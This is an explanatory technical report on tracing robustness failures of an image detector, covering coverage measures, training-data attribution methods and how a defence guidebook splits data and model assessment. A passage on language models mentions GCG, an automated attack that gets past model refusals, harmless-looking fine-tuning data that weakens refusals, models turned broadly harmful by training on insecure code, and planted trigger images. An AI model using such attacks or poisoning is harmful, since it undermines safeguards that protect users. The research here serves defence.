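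In the same experiment, Cody and colleagues continued training on uncovered images alone, and accuracy at 60, 75 and 90 degrees didn't improve. Mixing those images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Adding images from the wider regions where uncovered images occurred did help. This suggests collecting a broad range of snow scenes for the detector, not only the rarest combinations.

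### Which gaps matter

Many gaps are harmless. The detector may recognise a white truck on red soil even if it has never seen one. To find out which factors matter, Lanus and her colleagues developed a procedure that reverses the retraining test by creating gaps instead of filling them. For each combination of factors, they train a new model on a set that excludes it, keeping the size of the set and all other settings constant. They then compare the model's performance on test images with and without that combination.

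Lanus, Lee and Freeman report results for RarePlanes, a set of satellite images with labelled aircraft. Each p-value in the table is the probability of an effect at least as large as the observed one if the exclusion made no difference. Precision is the share of detections that are real aircraft.

| Factor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Biome, such as forest or desert | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
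| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Largest viewing angle | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

The results for biome and hour are convincing. Those for resolution and season would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for making ten comparisons. The high values for viewing angle mean only that the experiment detected no effect, so an engineer shouldn't assume that a gap there is safe. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because each pair of values from different factors needs at least one training run, and ten factors with four values each have 720 such pairs.

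Requiring each combination to appear only once is also a weak standard for training data. A single test can expose an ordinary software fault because the same inputs always trigger it, but a model learns from repeated examples. Coverage would be no higher with 2,000 photographs of patchy snow than with the 10. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) therefore extended the measures to include how often each combination occurs.

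Frequency is not a simple guide to performance either. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, varied the imbalance between combinations in one public dataset and trained several classical algorithms on it. Performance sometimes fell and sometimes rose as the imbalance grew, and adding data did not always remove the effect. They call this a pilot study, and the results may not carry over to image networks. Badorf, Durso and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning*, propose using differences in frequency both to build datasets and to validate models.

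### Conditions nobody labelled

Coverage can reveal gaps only in factors that somebody named and recorded. If the flight log's only entries for snow are "snow" and "no snow", no calculation on the log will show that patchy snow is missing.

One reply is to derive factors from a learned representation, as Cody and colleagues did with the autoencoder regions. Without the autoencoder factor, they found no correlation between coverage and error, because the loop and density factors hardly change when a digit is rotated. But they added it because they wanted a factor that depended on rotation, and an investigator who doesn't know what has changed cannot choose a representation that way.

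Cody and Freeman tested the idea more broadly, on six small public datasets. They used methods that learn a representation in which different classes lie further apart, then measured how well coverage distinguished correct from incorrect outputs. The learned factors did better than the original ones in 10 of 18 comparisons, about equally well in 5 and worse in 3. All three worse results came from the same dataset, on varieties of rice. The overall results are somewhat optimistic, because each comparison used the best of three methods and the representations were learned from all the data, including the test examples.

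Other tools do not use named factors. DataEval, a software library for checking datasets, represents each image as a point and looks for points with too few neighbours, by default fewer than 20. It could flag the 10 photographs of patchy snow, but it could not detect that such photographs were missing entirely, because it examines only the images in the dataset.

To find a condition that is absent from the training data, engineers need some images from the intended use, though these don't need labels. They can then measure how far these images are from the training data. Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) argue in *OT on the Map* that such a distance between regions could help people decide where to deploy a model. A large distance doesn't show what is different, so someone still has to look at the most distant images and recognise the missing condition, such as patchy snow. Annotators can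 then label it, and engineers can count it in the training set and ask for more photographs.

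## Finding the training examples behind a failure

Coverage measures help find conditions that a dataset lacks. But a failure can also come from photographs in the dataset, such as snow scenes with missing boxes, or summer scenes whose pale roofs train the detector to ignore pale rectangles. Training data attribution can help engineers find these photographs by estimating how much a model's error on a chosen input would change if the developers removed given examples and retrained the model.

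Engineers could measure each training photograph's effect directly by retraining the detector without it, but doing this for all 8,000 photographs would take 8,000 training runs, or 40,000 with five seeds each. Attribution methods try to predict the results from far fewer runs, sometimes only one. A high attribution score is therefore a reason to suspect an example, but engineers still have to retrain without it to confirm the suspicion.

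### The influence function

The oldest method, influence functions, comes from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

As before, J(θ) is the average loss over n training examples. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it, and L(z, θ) the loss on one training example z. The derivation needs two quantities from calculus:

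- The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on z at θ̂.
- The Hessian, H, is a table of how fast each slope of J changes as each parameter changes. It describes how sharply J curves upwards around its minimum.

We can remove z gradually by adding ε × L(z, θ) to J, where ε is a small number. At ε = −1/n, this term cancels z's share of the average, so z no longer affects training. Let Δ be the resulting change in the best parameters.

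1. At a minimum, every slope is zero. The gradient of J is therefore zero at θ̂, and the gradient of J + ε × L(z, θ) is zero at θ̂ + Δ.
2. If Δ is small, moving from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ changes the gradient of J by about H × Δ. As it started at zero, it is now about H × Δ.
3. The gradient of the loss on z changes slightly too, but ε multiplies that change. The product of two small numbers is negligible, which leaves H × Δ + ε × g(z) ≈ 0.
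4. Solving for Δ gives −ε × H⁻¹g(z), where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H. With ε = −1/n, Δ ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹g(z).
5. Multiplying Δ by the slopes of the loss on a test input t gives the predicted change in that loss:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × g(t) · H⁻¹g(z)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A positive result means z was helpful, because the loss would rise without it, and a negative result means z was harmful.

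H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the parameters. Removing z moves the parameters only a little in directions where J curves sharply, but a long way in directions where J is nearly flat.

### A worked example with four numbers

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and always outputs it. The training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on a number y is ½(θ − y)². The best θ is their mean, 4. On a test value of 2, the loss is ½(4 − 2)² = 2.

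The gradient for y is θ − y, and its slope is 1 for every example, so H = 1. For the example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing it will change θ by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. The gradient on the test value is 4 − 2 = 2, so the predicted change in test loss is 2 × (−1.5) = −3. Removing 10 actually leaves 1, 2 and 3, whose mean is 2, so the test loss falls from 2 to 0, a change of −2.

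The formula makes two errors here that partly cancel. First, it uses the curvature of all four examples, although removing the 10 also removes a quarter of that curvature. It therefore moves θ by −1.5 instead of the correct −1.5/0.75 = −2. Second, it treats the test loss as a straight line, although the slope falls from 2 at θ = 4 to 0 at θ = 2. The straight line overstates the fall in loss and predicts a final loss of −1, which is impossible for a squared difference. With the correct move of −2, it would have predicted a change in loss of −4, so the curvature error happens to cancel half of the straight-line error.

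| Example removed | Predicted change in test loss | True change |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | +1.0 | +1.56 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.72 |
| 10 | −3.0 | −2.0 |

All four predictions are the wrong size, but their order is correct, so an engineer who only wants to know which example to inspect first would get the right answer.

The errors shrink as the dataset grows because each example then has less weight. With 250 copies of each number in the training set, removing one 10 would change the test loss by −0.01199, and the formula predicts −0.012.

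Neural networks violate the formula's assumptions that training reaches the exact minimum of J and that J is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The Hessian, H, is also far too large to write out, with 10¹⁶ entries for a detector with 100 million parameters. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by computing only the products of H with particular lists of numbers. For a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, their predictions closely matched the results of actual retraining. For a neural network that hadn't finished converging, the correlation was still 0.86, but that network had only 2,616 parameters.

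### Following the training run

Other methods look at the steps that training actually took, so they don't need it to have reached a minimum. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes one of the simplest, TracIn, which uses copies of the model saved during training:

score(z, t) = η₁ × g₁(z) · g₁(t) + … + η_K × g_K(z) · g_K(t)

Here g_k is the gradient at saved copy k, and η_k is the learning rate, which sets the size of a training step. A step on z moves the parameters by −η × g(z), which changes the loss on t by about −η × g(z) · g(t). A positive score therefore means training on z lowered the loss on t.

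TracIn doesn't account for how later steps alter that change. In the example with four numbers, where the learning rate is 0.5, each later step halves any change to θ, so a change made ten steps before the end shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size. More careful methods multiply each change by the effect of every later step.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how well such methods work. They repeated training runs with one example left out of one step, then compared the predicted and actual effects by rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. They found that existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, whereas developers train most modern models with AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter and carries momentum from earlier steps.

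At the lowest learning rates in the study, using the correct algorithm raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for the language model GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B. At the highest rate for Llama, the correlation was only 0.28 even with the correct algorithm, because larger steps make the straight-line approximation less accurate.

### Datamodels and TRAK

A datamodel replaces the calculus with a regression. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output on one test input, and fit a linear formula that predicts this output from the list of examples in the subset:

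predicted output = the sum of τᵢ over all examples i in the subset

The coefficient τᵢ estimates how much example i contributes to the output. Suppose engineers train thousands of detectors, each on a random half of the 8,000 photographs. If the detectors trained on photograph 17 are, other things equal, less confident about a certain truck in snow, photograph 17 gets a negative coefficient. An ordinary regression needs at least as many detectors as coefficients, so this would take at least 8,000 training runs unless the engineers assume most photographs have no effect.

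TRAK is an approximation that needs less computation. It treats a trained model as if it were linear in its parameters, which allows a formula much like the influence function. It also uses a random projection to compress each gradient from millions of numbers to a short list, while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. With gradients compressed to 1,000 numbers, the table TRAK has to invert has a million entries instead of 10¹⁶.

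TRAK averages its scores over several trained models because a single model's scores depend on chance. A typical application uses 100 models, each trained on half the data, so TRAK still takes a lot of computation, even if it takes less than the alternatives.

### MAGIC

In 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, showed how to compute the influence function exactly for large models. Their method treats the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiates it:

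1. Train the model with every source of chance fixed, so that the run is repeatable.
2. Compute the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final parameters.
3. Go back through the run one step at a time. At each step, calculate how a slightly different weight on each example in use would have changed the test loss, and carry the gradient back to the step before.
4. Add up the contributions of each example over all steps.

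To check the predictions, they removed a random 1 per cent of the training data, retrained with the same seed and measured the loss on a test input. They repeated this for many random removals and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, which researchers call the linear datamodeling score. This score is the measure of agreement in the rest of this section unless stated otherwise.

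For ResNet-9, an image network trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's agreement was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The comparison is slightly unfair to TRAK, which is designed to predict the average over many seeds, whereas this test was of predictions for one particular model.

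For each test input, MAGIC takes about three to five times as long as training the model. On CIFAR-10, that was 15 minutes on one A100 processor. TRAK and a similar method, EK-FAC, took 20 to 100 times as long for a single input, but their running time hardly rises as inputs are added, so they become faster than MAGIC when there are enough inputs.

MAGIC can differentiate any smooth quantity that depends on the model, including the average loss over all 180 images behind the errors in snow. The engineers need to explain an average over this subgroup anyway, and a single calculation takes as much compute as three to five training runs. Tracing each error separately would take as much as 540 to 900 runs.

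*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to trace many inputs individually. Each calculation measures a weighted mixture of test inputs, and an algorithm called SPELL estimates each input's scores from these mixtures. For 500 images, 100 calculations gave an agreement of 0.45, compared with 0.91 for all 500. For a small language model, the figures were 0.55 and 0.995. Using a fifth as many calculations therefore roughly halved the agreement.

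### Repairing a subgroup failure

To repair a model, engineers would remove selected examples that all push the model in the same direction, so high agreement on random removals doesn't show that attribution can repair anything. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, tested repair directly on classification tasks whose training data contain a known shortcut. In one, CelebA-Age, a model has to classify faces as young or old, but most of the young faces are women and most of the old ones are men.

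D3M needs a small validation set with subgroup labels, but no such labels on the training data. It has four steps:

1. Use TRAK to estimate how much each training example helps or harms the model on each validation image.
2. Average these scores within each subgroup.
3. Combine the subgroup averages into one score per training example, with a weight of exp(loss) for each subgroup, so that badly served subgroups count most.
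4. Remove every training example whose combined score is negative, and retrain.

If the vehicle detector had an average loss of 2.0 in snow and 0.1 elsewhere, snow would receive 87 per cent of the weight in step 3. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The last column is for a version that divides the validation images by the training examples they depend on, without subgroup labels.

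| Task | Shortcut | Before | D3M | Without subgroup labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA-Age | sex | 56.7 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| CelebA-Blond | sex | 45.9 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| Waterbirds | background | 57.9 | 87.2 | 81.0 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | negation | 67.2 | 76.0 | 75.0 |

The experiment is a retraining test as defined earlier, since only the data changed. On CelebA-Age, Jain and colleagues also removed equal numbers of random examples as a control, and D3M did better. The table doesn't include the spread between training runs, but gains of 9 to 44 points are large enough that they are unlikely to be chance.

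Balancing the groups in CelebA-Age by deletion would have meant discarding 30,000 of 50,000 photographs, whereas D3M needed to remove only about 10,000. When the researchers sorted the training photographs by other recorded attributes, the worst-scoring groups included "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows, and many of the photographs in the worst-scoring groups were mislabelled. Removing the five worst-scoring groups raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4 per cent. This was less than D3M achieved, but it gives a reviewer five clearly defined groups to check instead of a list of 10,000 file names.

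Attribution isn't always necessary for such a repair. If the training data have subgroup labels, developers can reweight the data so that every group counts equally. Reweighting scored 75.6 per cent on CelebA-Age, the same as D3M, and 88.4 per cent on CelebA-Blond, although it did worse on the other two tasks. The developers of the vehicle detector already know which photographs show snow, so they should try reweighting first. Attribution would help more with a condition that nobody labelled.

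People can also use the scores to decide which labels to check first. Koh and Liang reversed the label, spam or not spam, on 10 per cent of 4,147 training emails, then simulated a person checking the emails one by one. Starting with the most influential emails restored accuracy in fewer checks than starting with the highest-loss emails or going in random order. However, these wrong labels were random. Missing boxes concentrated in images of snow might be harder to find, because the detector would have learned to leave out the same boxes.

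### Evidence from language models

Most recent work on attribution concerns language models, whose training sets are too large for anyone to read. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) investigated why fine-tuning a model on harmless-looking instructions can weaken its refusal of dangerous requests. The examples responsible are hard to find with text-based filters.

Their method scores a training example by how closely its gradient aligns with the gradients of unsafe responses. It leaves out the Hessian and uses only the last four blocks of the network, which let them score all 939,343 examples of a public fine-tuning dataset in about an hour on eight H100 processors. They removed the highest-scoring 20 per cent of examples and trained three families of models on the rest. This reduced the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that gets past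 a model's refusals, by up to 22 per cent compared with training on the full dataset. The method also beat a filter in which another language model judged the examples, and it largely preserved the models' other abilities.

The removed examples included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to run software tools. A person checking for harmful content would probably have approved both.

The same researchers tested whether insecure computer code would score higher than closely matched secure code, using models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. The AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. Gradient alignment can therefore help filter a large dataset even though it is weak evidence against any single example.

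MAGIC's results depend on how much of the training run it has to trace. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic, then compared MAGIC's predictions with the outcomes of retraining.

| Model | What MAGIC traced | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Gemma-2B | fine-tuning | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
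| 92 million parameters | fine-tuning on 2,048 examples | 0.995 | Chen and colleagues |
| 152 million parameters | 100 steps from a saved copy | 0.86–0.99 | Lee and colleagues |
| 86 million parameters | the full run, 30,518 steps | 0.17–0.22 | Lee and colleagues |

MAGIC is very accurate for fine-tuning and short stretches of training, but it failed on a complete run from scratch, even with a small model. The full-run result comes from two seeds with 12 retrained models each and isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

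Other methods have had mixed results. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a best agreement of 0.11 on a model with 14 million parameters, after a wide search for good settings. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the real effect of removing or reweighting examples. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula for text search, has outperformed gradient methods on some benchmarks and done worse on others.

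### Objections and replies

One objection is that deep networks are too unstable for this kind of calculation. If a tiny change in the weight of one example can send training in a completely different direction, no simple score can predict the effect of removing it. Ilyas and Engstrom agree that many standard training routines behave this way. In the full run that Lee and colleagues tried to trace, the gradient grew by at least 0.4 per cent at every backward step. Over 30,518 steps, this multiplies it by more than 10⁵², and nearly half of the scores overflowed the computer's number format. Capping the gradient kept the scores finite, but these were the scores that barely agreed with retraining.

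The usual solution is to trace only part of the run. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred ordinary training steps at the start often make the rest of the run stable enough to trace. But the scores then leave out the effect of examples used in those steps. Developers can also choose a smoother training routine, but engineers investigating a detector already in service would then be studying a different training run from the one that produced it.

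The effect of removing a group of examples can also differ from the sum of their individual effects. Attribution methods usually predict the group's effect by adding the scores of its members. In the example with four numbers, the formula predicts that removing 1 and 2 together will raise the test loss by 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5. It actually rises by 8.1, twice the sum of the true effects of removing each number alone, because when only one is removed, the other partly compensates for it.

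*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) proposed a formula with an additional term for such interactions, which improved the predictions for linear models. The problem remains for deep networks. With ResNet-9, the agreement Chen and colleagues measured for MAGIC fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5 per cent of the data instead of 1 per cent.

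Engineers can avoid the problem by using scores only to choose a group, then removing the whole group and retraining. Lee and colleagues did this with the four kinds of arithmetic text in their training data. Without the worked examples, the model solved 0 of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed an equal amount of random text instead. It solved 126 without the simple facts, such as single sums, and removing either of the other two kinds made little difference. The effects followed the order that the attribution scores suggested. With only four groups, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24, so this evidence is encouraging but modest.

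Scores also depend on the random seed. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or training algorithms. The rankings of blocks by how harmful they looked were almost unrelated across runs, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. However, the patterns for whole kinds of text did recur.

Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish between explaining one model and predicting what a training procedure would produce on average. An investigator who wants to know why the fielded detector missed a certain truck needs scores for that detector, and its seed is part of the explanation. A developer who wants to repair the dataset needs effects that hold for any seed, which means averaging the scores over several runs. *LoRIF* (2026), which presents a method for very large models, averages scores this way when comparing them with the effect of removing single examples.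 For the vehicle detector, a finding that snow photographs from the November flight do harm is more likely to hold after retraining than a finding about photograph 17.

Attribution can score only examples that are in the training data, which is its most serious limitation for tracing robustness failures. Koh and Liang illustrate this with a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The original training data included 24 children under ten, of whom 3 had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving 3 returns among 4 children, and the model trained on the remaining data misclassified many of the children in the test set.

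For one of these errors, the influence function identified the 4 remaining children, each of whom had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next patient. Their records were correct, but the data was defective because the other 20 children were missing. Deleting the records of the 3 children with harmful scores would have made the data worse.

The scores were still a useful clue, because such a heavy dependence on four patients suggests that the data contain too few like them. An engineer could count the children in the training set and compare the number with the hospital's records. Attribution can also help engineers choose among new examples they have collected. In principle, they can add candidate photographs to the training set with a weight of zero and calculate how raising that weight would change the test loss.

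Suppose that attribution for the vehicle detector ranks 300 summer photographs of pale roofs as the most harmful training examples. Removing them raises the detector's average score in snow from 55 to 60 per cent but causes more false alarms on roofs. Adding 2,000 snow photographs raised the average score to 82 per cent, but no attribution method could have scored those photographs before they were taken on a winter flight.

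## How the data process and the model process divide the work

To trace the snow failure, engineers need the test scores, the training photographs, the flight records and the means to retrain the detector. In a defence programme, no single group is likely to have all four. In the 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense divides the work between the model process, used to establish how badly a model can perform, and the data process, used to look for the causes.

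### What each process has to examine

Towards the end of the guidebook, a table matches six issues in machine learning with eight kinds of approval, such as safety, cybersecurity and airworthiness. The data process and the model process are two of the eight, and these are their entries:

| Issue | Data process | Model process |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the data | bias, privacy, coverage, representativeness, etc. | – |
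| Human-machine teaming | – | operator trust, explainability |
| Brittleness | – | reproducibility |
| Robustness | root causes of robustness failure | worst-case behaviour |
| Vulnerability to attack | – | – |
| Development pipeline | synthetic data, normalisation, etc. | alignment of the objective function |

The safety, cybersecurity and airworthiness approvals have the same entry under robustness as the model process. Four groups of assessors therefore look for the failure, but only the data process has an entry about its causes.

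The Department of Defense is more cautious in the text accompanying the table, where robustness concerns the data process only to the extent that failures "can sometimes be traced to data issues". The table omits "sometimes", so anyone who reads only the table could conclude that every robustness failure starts in the data. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) showed the same entries without the qualification in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a webinar about the guidebook.

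The table also leaves both cells for vulnerability empty, although in the text the data process includes the search for poisoned data and the model process includes the search for weaknesses to adversarial inputs. Because the table is incomplete, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the wording of one cell.

According to the text, the data process also covers how developers collected, cleaned, scaled and augmented the data, and how they divided it into training, validation and test sets. The model process covers the developers' precautions against overfitting (learning accidental patterns in the training data), whether the objective suits the mission, and any techniques they used to make the model more robust. The model process therefore also covers several possible causes of a robustness failure, though the table doesn't list them as causes.

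### Which check should catch which defect

Most of the assignments below follow the Department of Defense's lists of questions for the data process. The guidebook doesn't list shortcuts, so they appear under validation, the closest match.

| Defect | Check | Example from the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt files, wrong labels, missing fields | Verification | snow-covered vehicles without boxes |
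| Mixed units or faulty scaling | Verification | altitudes in feet and metres |
| Deliberate tampering | Verification | planted images with a trigger |
| Outdated examples | Verification | no trucks under the new netting |
| Missing or rare conditions | Validation | only 10 photographs of patchy snow |
| Too many examples of one thing | Validation | a vehicle in 90% of photographs |
| Shortcuts | Validation | nearly every vehicle on a road |
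| Unrealistic synthetic images | Validation | pasted trucks with crisp outlines |
| No label for an important condition | Validation | flight log without "patchy snow" |
| Sound data, wrong use | Accreditation | summer photographs for Norway |

Some defects fall under both verification and validation, and too few data is the clearest case. Verification checks whether there are enough data to train a model with the desired functions, while validation checks whether the data are comprehensive for the mission. Suppose the verifier passes a dataset of 8,000 photographs because a detector trains well on it, and the validator passes it because it includes snow. Each could assume that the other had checked whether 100 snow photographs are enough. The guidebook's glossary leaves unclear whose job that is, because it defines coverage, which belongs to validation, in terms of sufficiency for training,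 which belongs to verification.

Bias is similar. Verification has to establish that the data are free of unwanted bias, and validation that they are statistically representative. If nine in ten of the snow photographs show military trucks, a reviewer could put the problem under either heading. But the glossary defines unwanted bias as a pattern in which a model's outputs consistently favour some identifiable groups over others, so someone who verifies the data before training can look for correlations that might produce the pattern but cannot observe the pattern itself.

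The Department includes timeliness in verification, so outdated data are classified as a verification problem. But only someone who knows the mission can judge whether a photograph is out of date, because that depends on what opponents and vehicles look like now.

A defect can also arise in work covered by one check and cause harm that another check is meant to catch. Jordan and Sparrow link verification to cleaning, transforming and normalising the data, and validation to sampling and partitioning. The program that discarded 2,000 bright snow photographs was part of the cleaning, but it reduced coverage, which is a matter for validation. A validator who counted the 2,100 snow photographs in the original collection would have approved it, so the validator has to count again after the cleaning to catch the loss.

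### The snow failure, from report to decision

Suppose a contractor built the detector and a government test team finds that it is right on only 220 of 400 snow images. The team reports this to the programme manager, who is in charge of developing the system.

Investigators will want the image files, but if the developers receive all 400, they can tune the detector to them, and a good score on those images will then be weak evidence of how it performs on others. For operational tests, which judge a system under realistic conditions of use, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) forbids sharing independent test data with developers. The same reasoning applies to the snow images, even in a developmental test. As a compromise, the team could release the images from some flights and keep the rest. If it releases 100 images and keeps 300, the standard error of a 55 per cent score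 rises only from 2.5 to 2.9 points.

The programme manager then needs someone to examine the training data. The Department of Defense expects the data scientists who prepare a dataset to be "heavily involved in, if not solely responsible for," its assessment. The investigators may therefore be the same contractor staff who failed to notice the missing boxes. They know the photographs better than anyone, but they have a reason to prefer an explanation other than faulty data. Government testers can run their own checks, though the Department expects them to consult those data scientists closely.

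Investigators can start with the data card, a short document in which developers describe a dataset. The Department recommends that it give the data's source, purpose and dates, every transformation, any synthetic additions and the known limitations. The detector's card might show that all the snow photographs came from one flight, which would be a possible cause of the failure in addition to the missing boxes.

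Choosing between the candidates requires retraining the detector. Testers do not normally take part in training, and the people who assess the data may not be able to do it either, so the retraining test needs all the groups. The data investigators specify the changed datasets, the developers train the fifteen models, and the test team scores them on the snow images it kept back. If the developers scored the models on the 100 released images, they would be evaluating their own repair.

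The authority that accredited the detector can reconsider the approval before the cause is known, because a score of 55 per cent in snow is unacceptable whatever produced it. It can exclude snow from the approved use, or withdraw the approval if the unit cannot avoid snow. The cause matters for repairing the detector and for any other model trained on the same photographs.

The dataset has its own accreditation, which could stay in force for desert use. If different authorities approve the data and the model, they need to tell each other their decisions.

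If the developers retrain the detector, the authority must consider both a new model and a new dataset. The Department of Defense notes that frequent retraining puts a particular burden on accreditation, because someone has to judge which revised models need validating again. A detector retrained with 2,000 extra snow photographs would need it, because adding a quarter more data could change its performance in other conditions. In the manual, the department tells operational testers to support monitoring of systems already in service, including ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode when a system performs poorly.

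### An Air Force targeting model

A test of an experimental target recognition program shows how easily people can settle on the data as the cause. Major General Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described the test in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) picked up the story in December 2021.

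The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, although it was 90 percent confident that it was right. He attributed the errors to "the wrong training data" rather than to the algorithm.

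The drop in performance is credible because a senior official described it in public and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But its size is unknown because Defense One doesn't report the number of images or the original accuracy, only that the program performed well when conditions were perfect.

Simpson's explanation is only an assertion. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together. The explanation could be correct if the training data had few views from above. But the second sensor might also have produced values on a different scale, and the fault could then lie in the software that prepared the images. The scoring method could matter too. Suppose a program finds each missile 70 per cent of the time, its misses are independent, and an image counts as correct only if the program finds every missile. It would be right on 70 per cent of images with one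 missile but only 24 per cent of images with four (0.7⁴), with no change in its ability to recognise a missile.

Testers could distinguish between these explanations by scoring the same program on all eight combinations of sensor, angle and single or multiple missiles. If the angle mattered most, developers could add views from above and retrain. The story mentions neither step, but it quotes Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, who explains that such failures arise when training data contain too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Her explanation fits this case, but it is a general one, not an investigation of this program.

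It is also unclear whether this was a robustness failure. It was if the Air Force intended the program to work with both sensors, but not if the program was meant only for single missiles at an oblique angle, because the test was then outside its intended use. The story describes the failure as "brittle AI", although a new sensor and a new angle are more than a very small change in the input. Whatever the intended use, an accreditation record that listed the sensor and angles in the training data would have shown the testers that their test conditions were different.

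Later accounts can make such evidence seem stronger than it is. Military Times describes the 25 per cent as the program's accuracy "in real conditions", whereas the original story says only that the data came from a different sensor, at a different angle. The Military Times article also gives figures for Maven, a Pentagon system that identifies objects in images. Its accuracy was roughly 60 per cent overall but below 30 per cent in adverse conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Those figures are better evidence of a robustness failure because they show lower accuracy in adverse conditions, but they don't indicate a cause.

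### The reasoning behind the division

The passage on robustness in the guidebook contains no explicit argument for giving root causes to the data process. The reasoning presumably runs like this:

1. Tests of the trained model reveal robustness failures.
2. Some of these failures have causes in the data.
3. The people who assess the data can identify those causes.
4. Finding the root causes of robustness failure therefore belongs to the data process.

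Tests reveal failures if they include the right conditions. For this reason, the Department of Defense's manual for operational tests requires independent test data to contain examples unlike those in training. But the department acknowledges in the guidebook that the government sometimes cannot query a model separately from the system around it. A test may then show that an aircraft's warning system fails in snow without showing whether the detector, the camera or the display is responsible. Some failures are instead found by starting from the data, as when a reviewer notices that it lacks patchy snow and asks for a test of that condition.

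It is well established that some failures have causes in the data. Jain and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by up to 44 points by removing training examples and changing nothing else. Their result does not show how common such failures are.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that data assessors can identify the causes, rather than just find defects. The Department suggests exploratory data analysis, which includes histograms, box plots and similar ways to look for outliers, errors and gaps. Assessors using these methods would find that only 100 photographs show snow, but showing that this shortage caused the failure takes retraining. Jordan and Sparrow note that the link between a model and its training data makes the effect of corrupted data "difficult to ferret out".

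The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. If only some failures have causes in the data, it follows at most that the data process should look for those causes. This narrower division makes sense because the data assessors have the flight records, the labels and the history of every transformation, and without an explicit duty to look, they might regard a failed test as outside their responsibility. But someone still has to decide, for each failure, whether to look for the cause in the data.

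### Objections and the guidebook's replies

The Department of Defense extends the data assessors' role across the whole life cycle, from verification before development to the accreditation of datasets for new missions after fielding. This is its reply to the objection that the assessors may finish before the model exists, and so cannot trace a failure that nobody has yet observed. The Department also wants testers to help test prototype models early, while the data are still under review. Some of its questions for data accreditation can be answered only once a model exists, such as whether performance "degrade[s] gracefully at the boundaries".

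This answers the objection in principle. A team that assesses the snow photographs while developers train prototypes could discover the problem months before the final test. The answer is less complete after fielding, because the Department describes a role in approving data for new missions, not in investigating failures in existing ones. The Department also says that testers should investigate changes in performance, that revised data and models may need to be assessed again, and that programmes will have to keep funding test teams they might otherwise have disbanded. But if the detector's programme has disbanded its data team, there may be nobody left who remembers how the annotators handled snow.

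The training objective raises a different problem, because it can cause a robustness failure but is listed in the model column. An investigator who looks only at the data will report a shortage of snow and recommend more flights, when giving snow more weight in the objective might have been enough. The guidebook's "sometimes" allows for this. The guidebook also makes checking the objective against the mission's priorities part of the model process, but the two processes still have to compare their findings.

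The guidebook also suggests a partial test for telling the two causes apart. For models that predict numbers, the Department of Defense notes that training to minimise the largest error gives a bound on how robust a model can be with the available data. The detector's developers could similarly train on the same 8,000 photographs to minimise the error of the worst subgroup. If the score in snow rose from 55 to 80 per cent, the objective would be a large part of the cause. If it stayed near 55, the objective would not be the main obstacle, and the investigators could examine the photographs or the form of the function.

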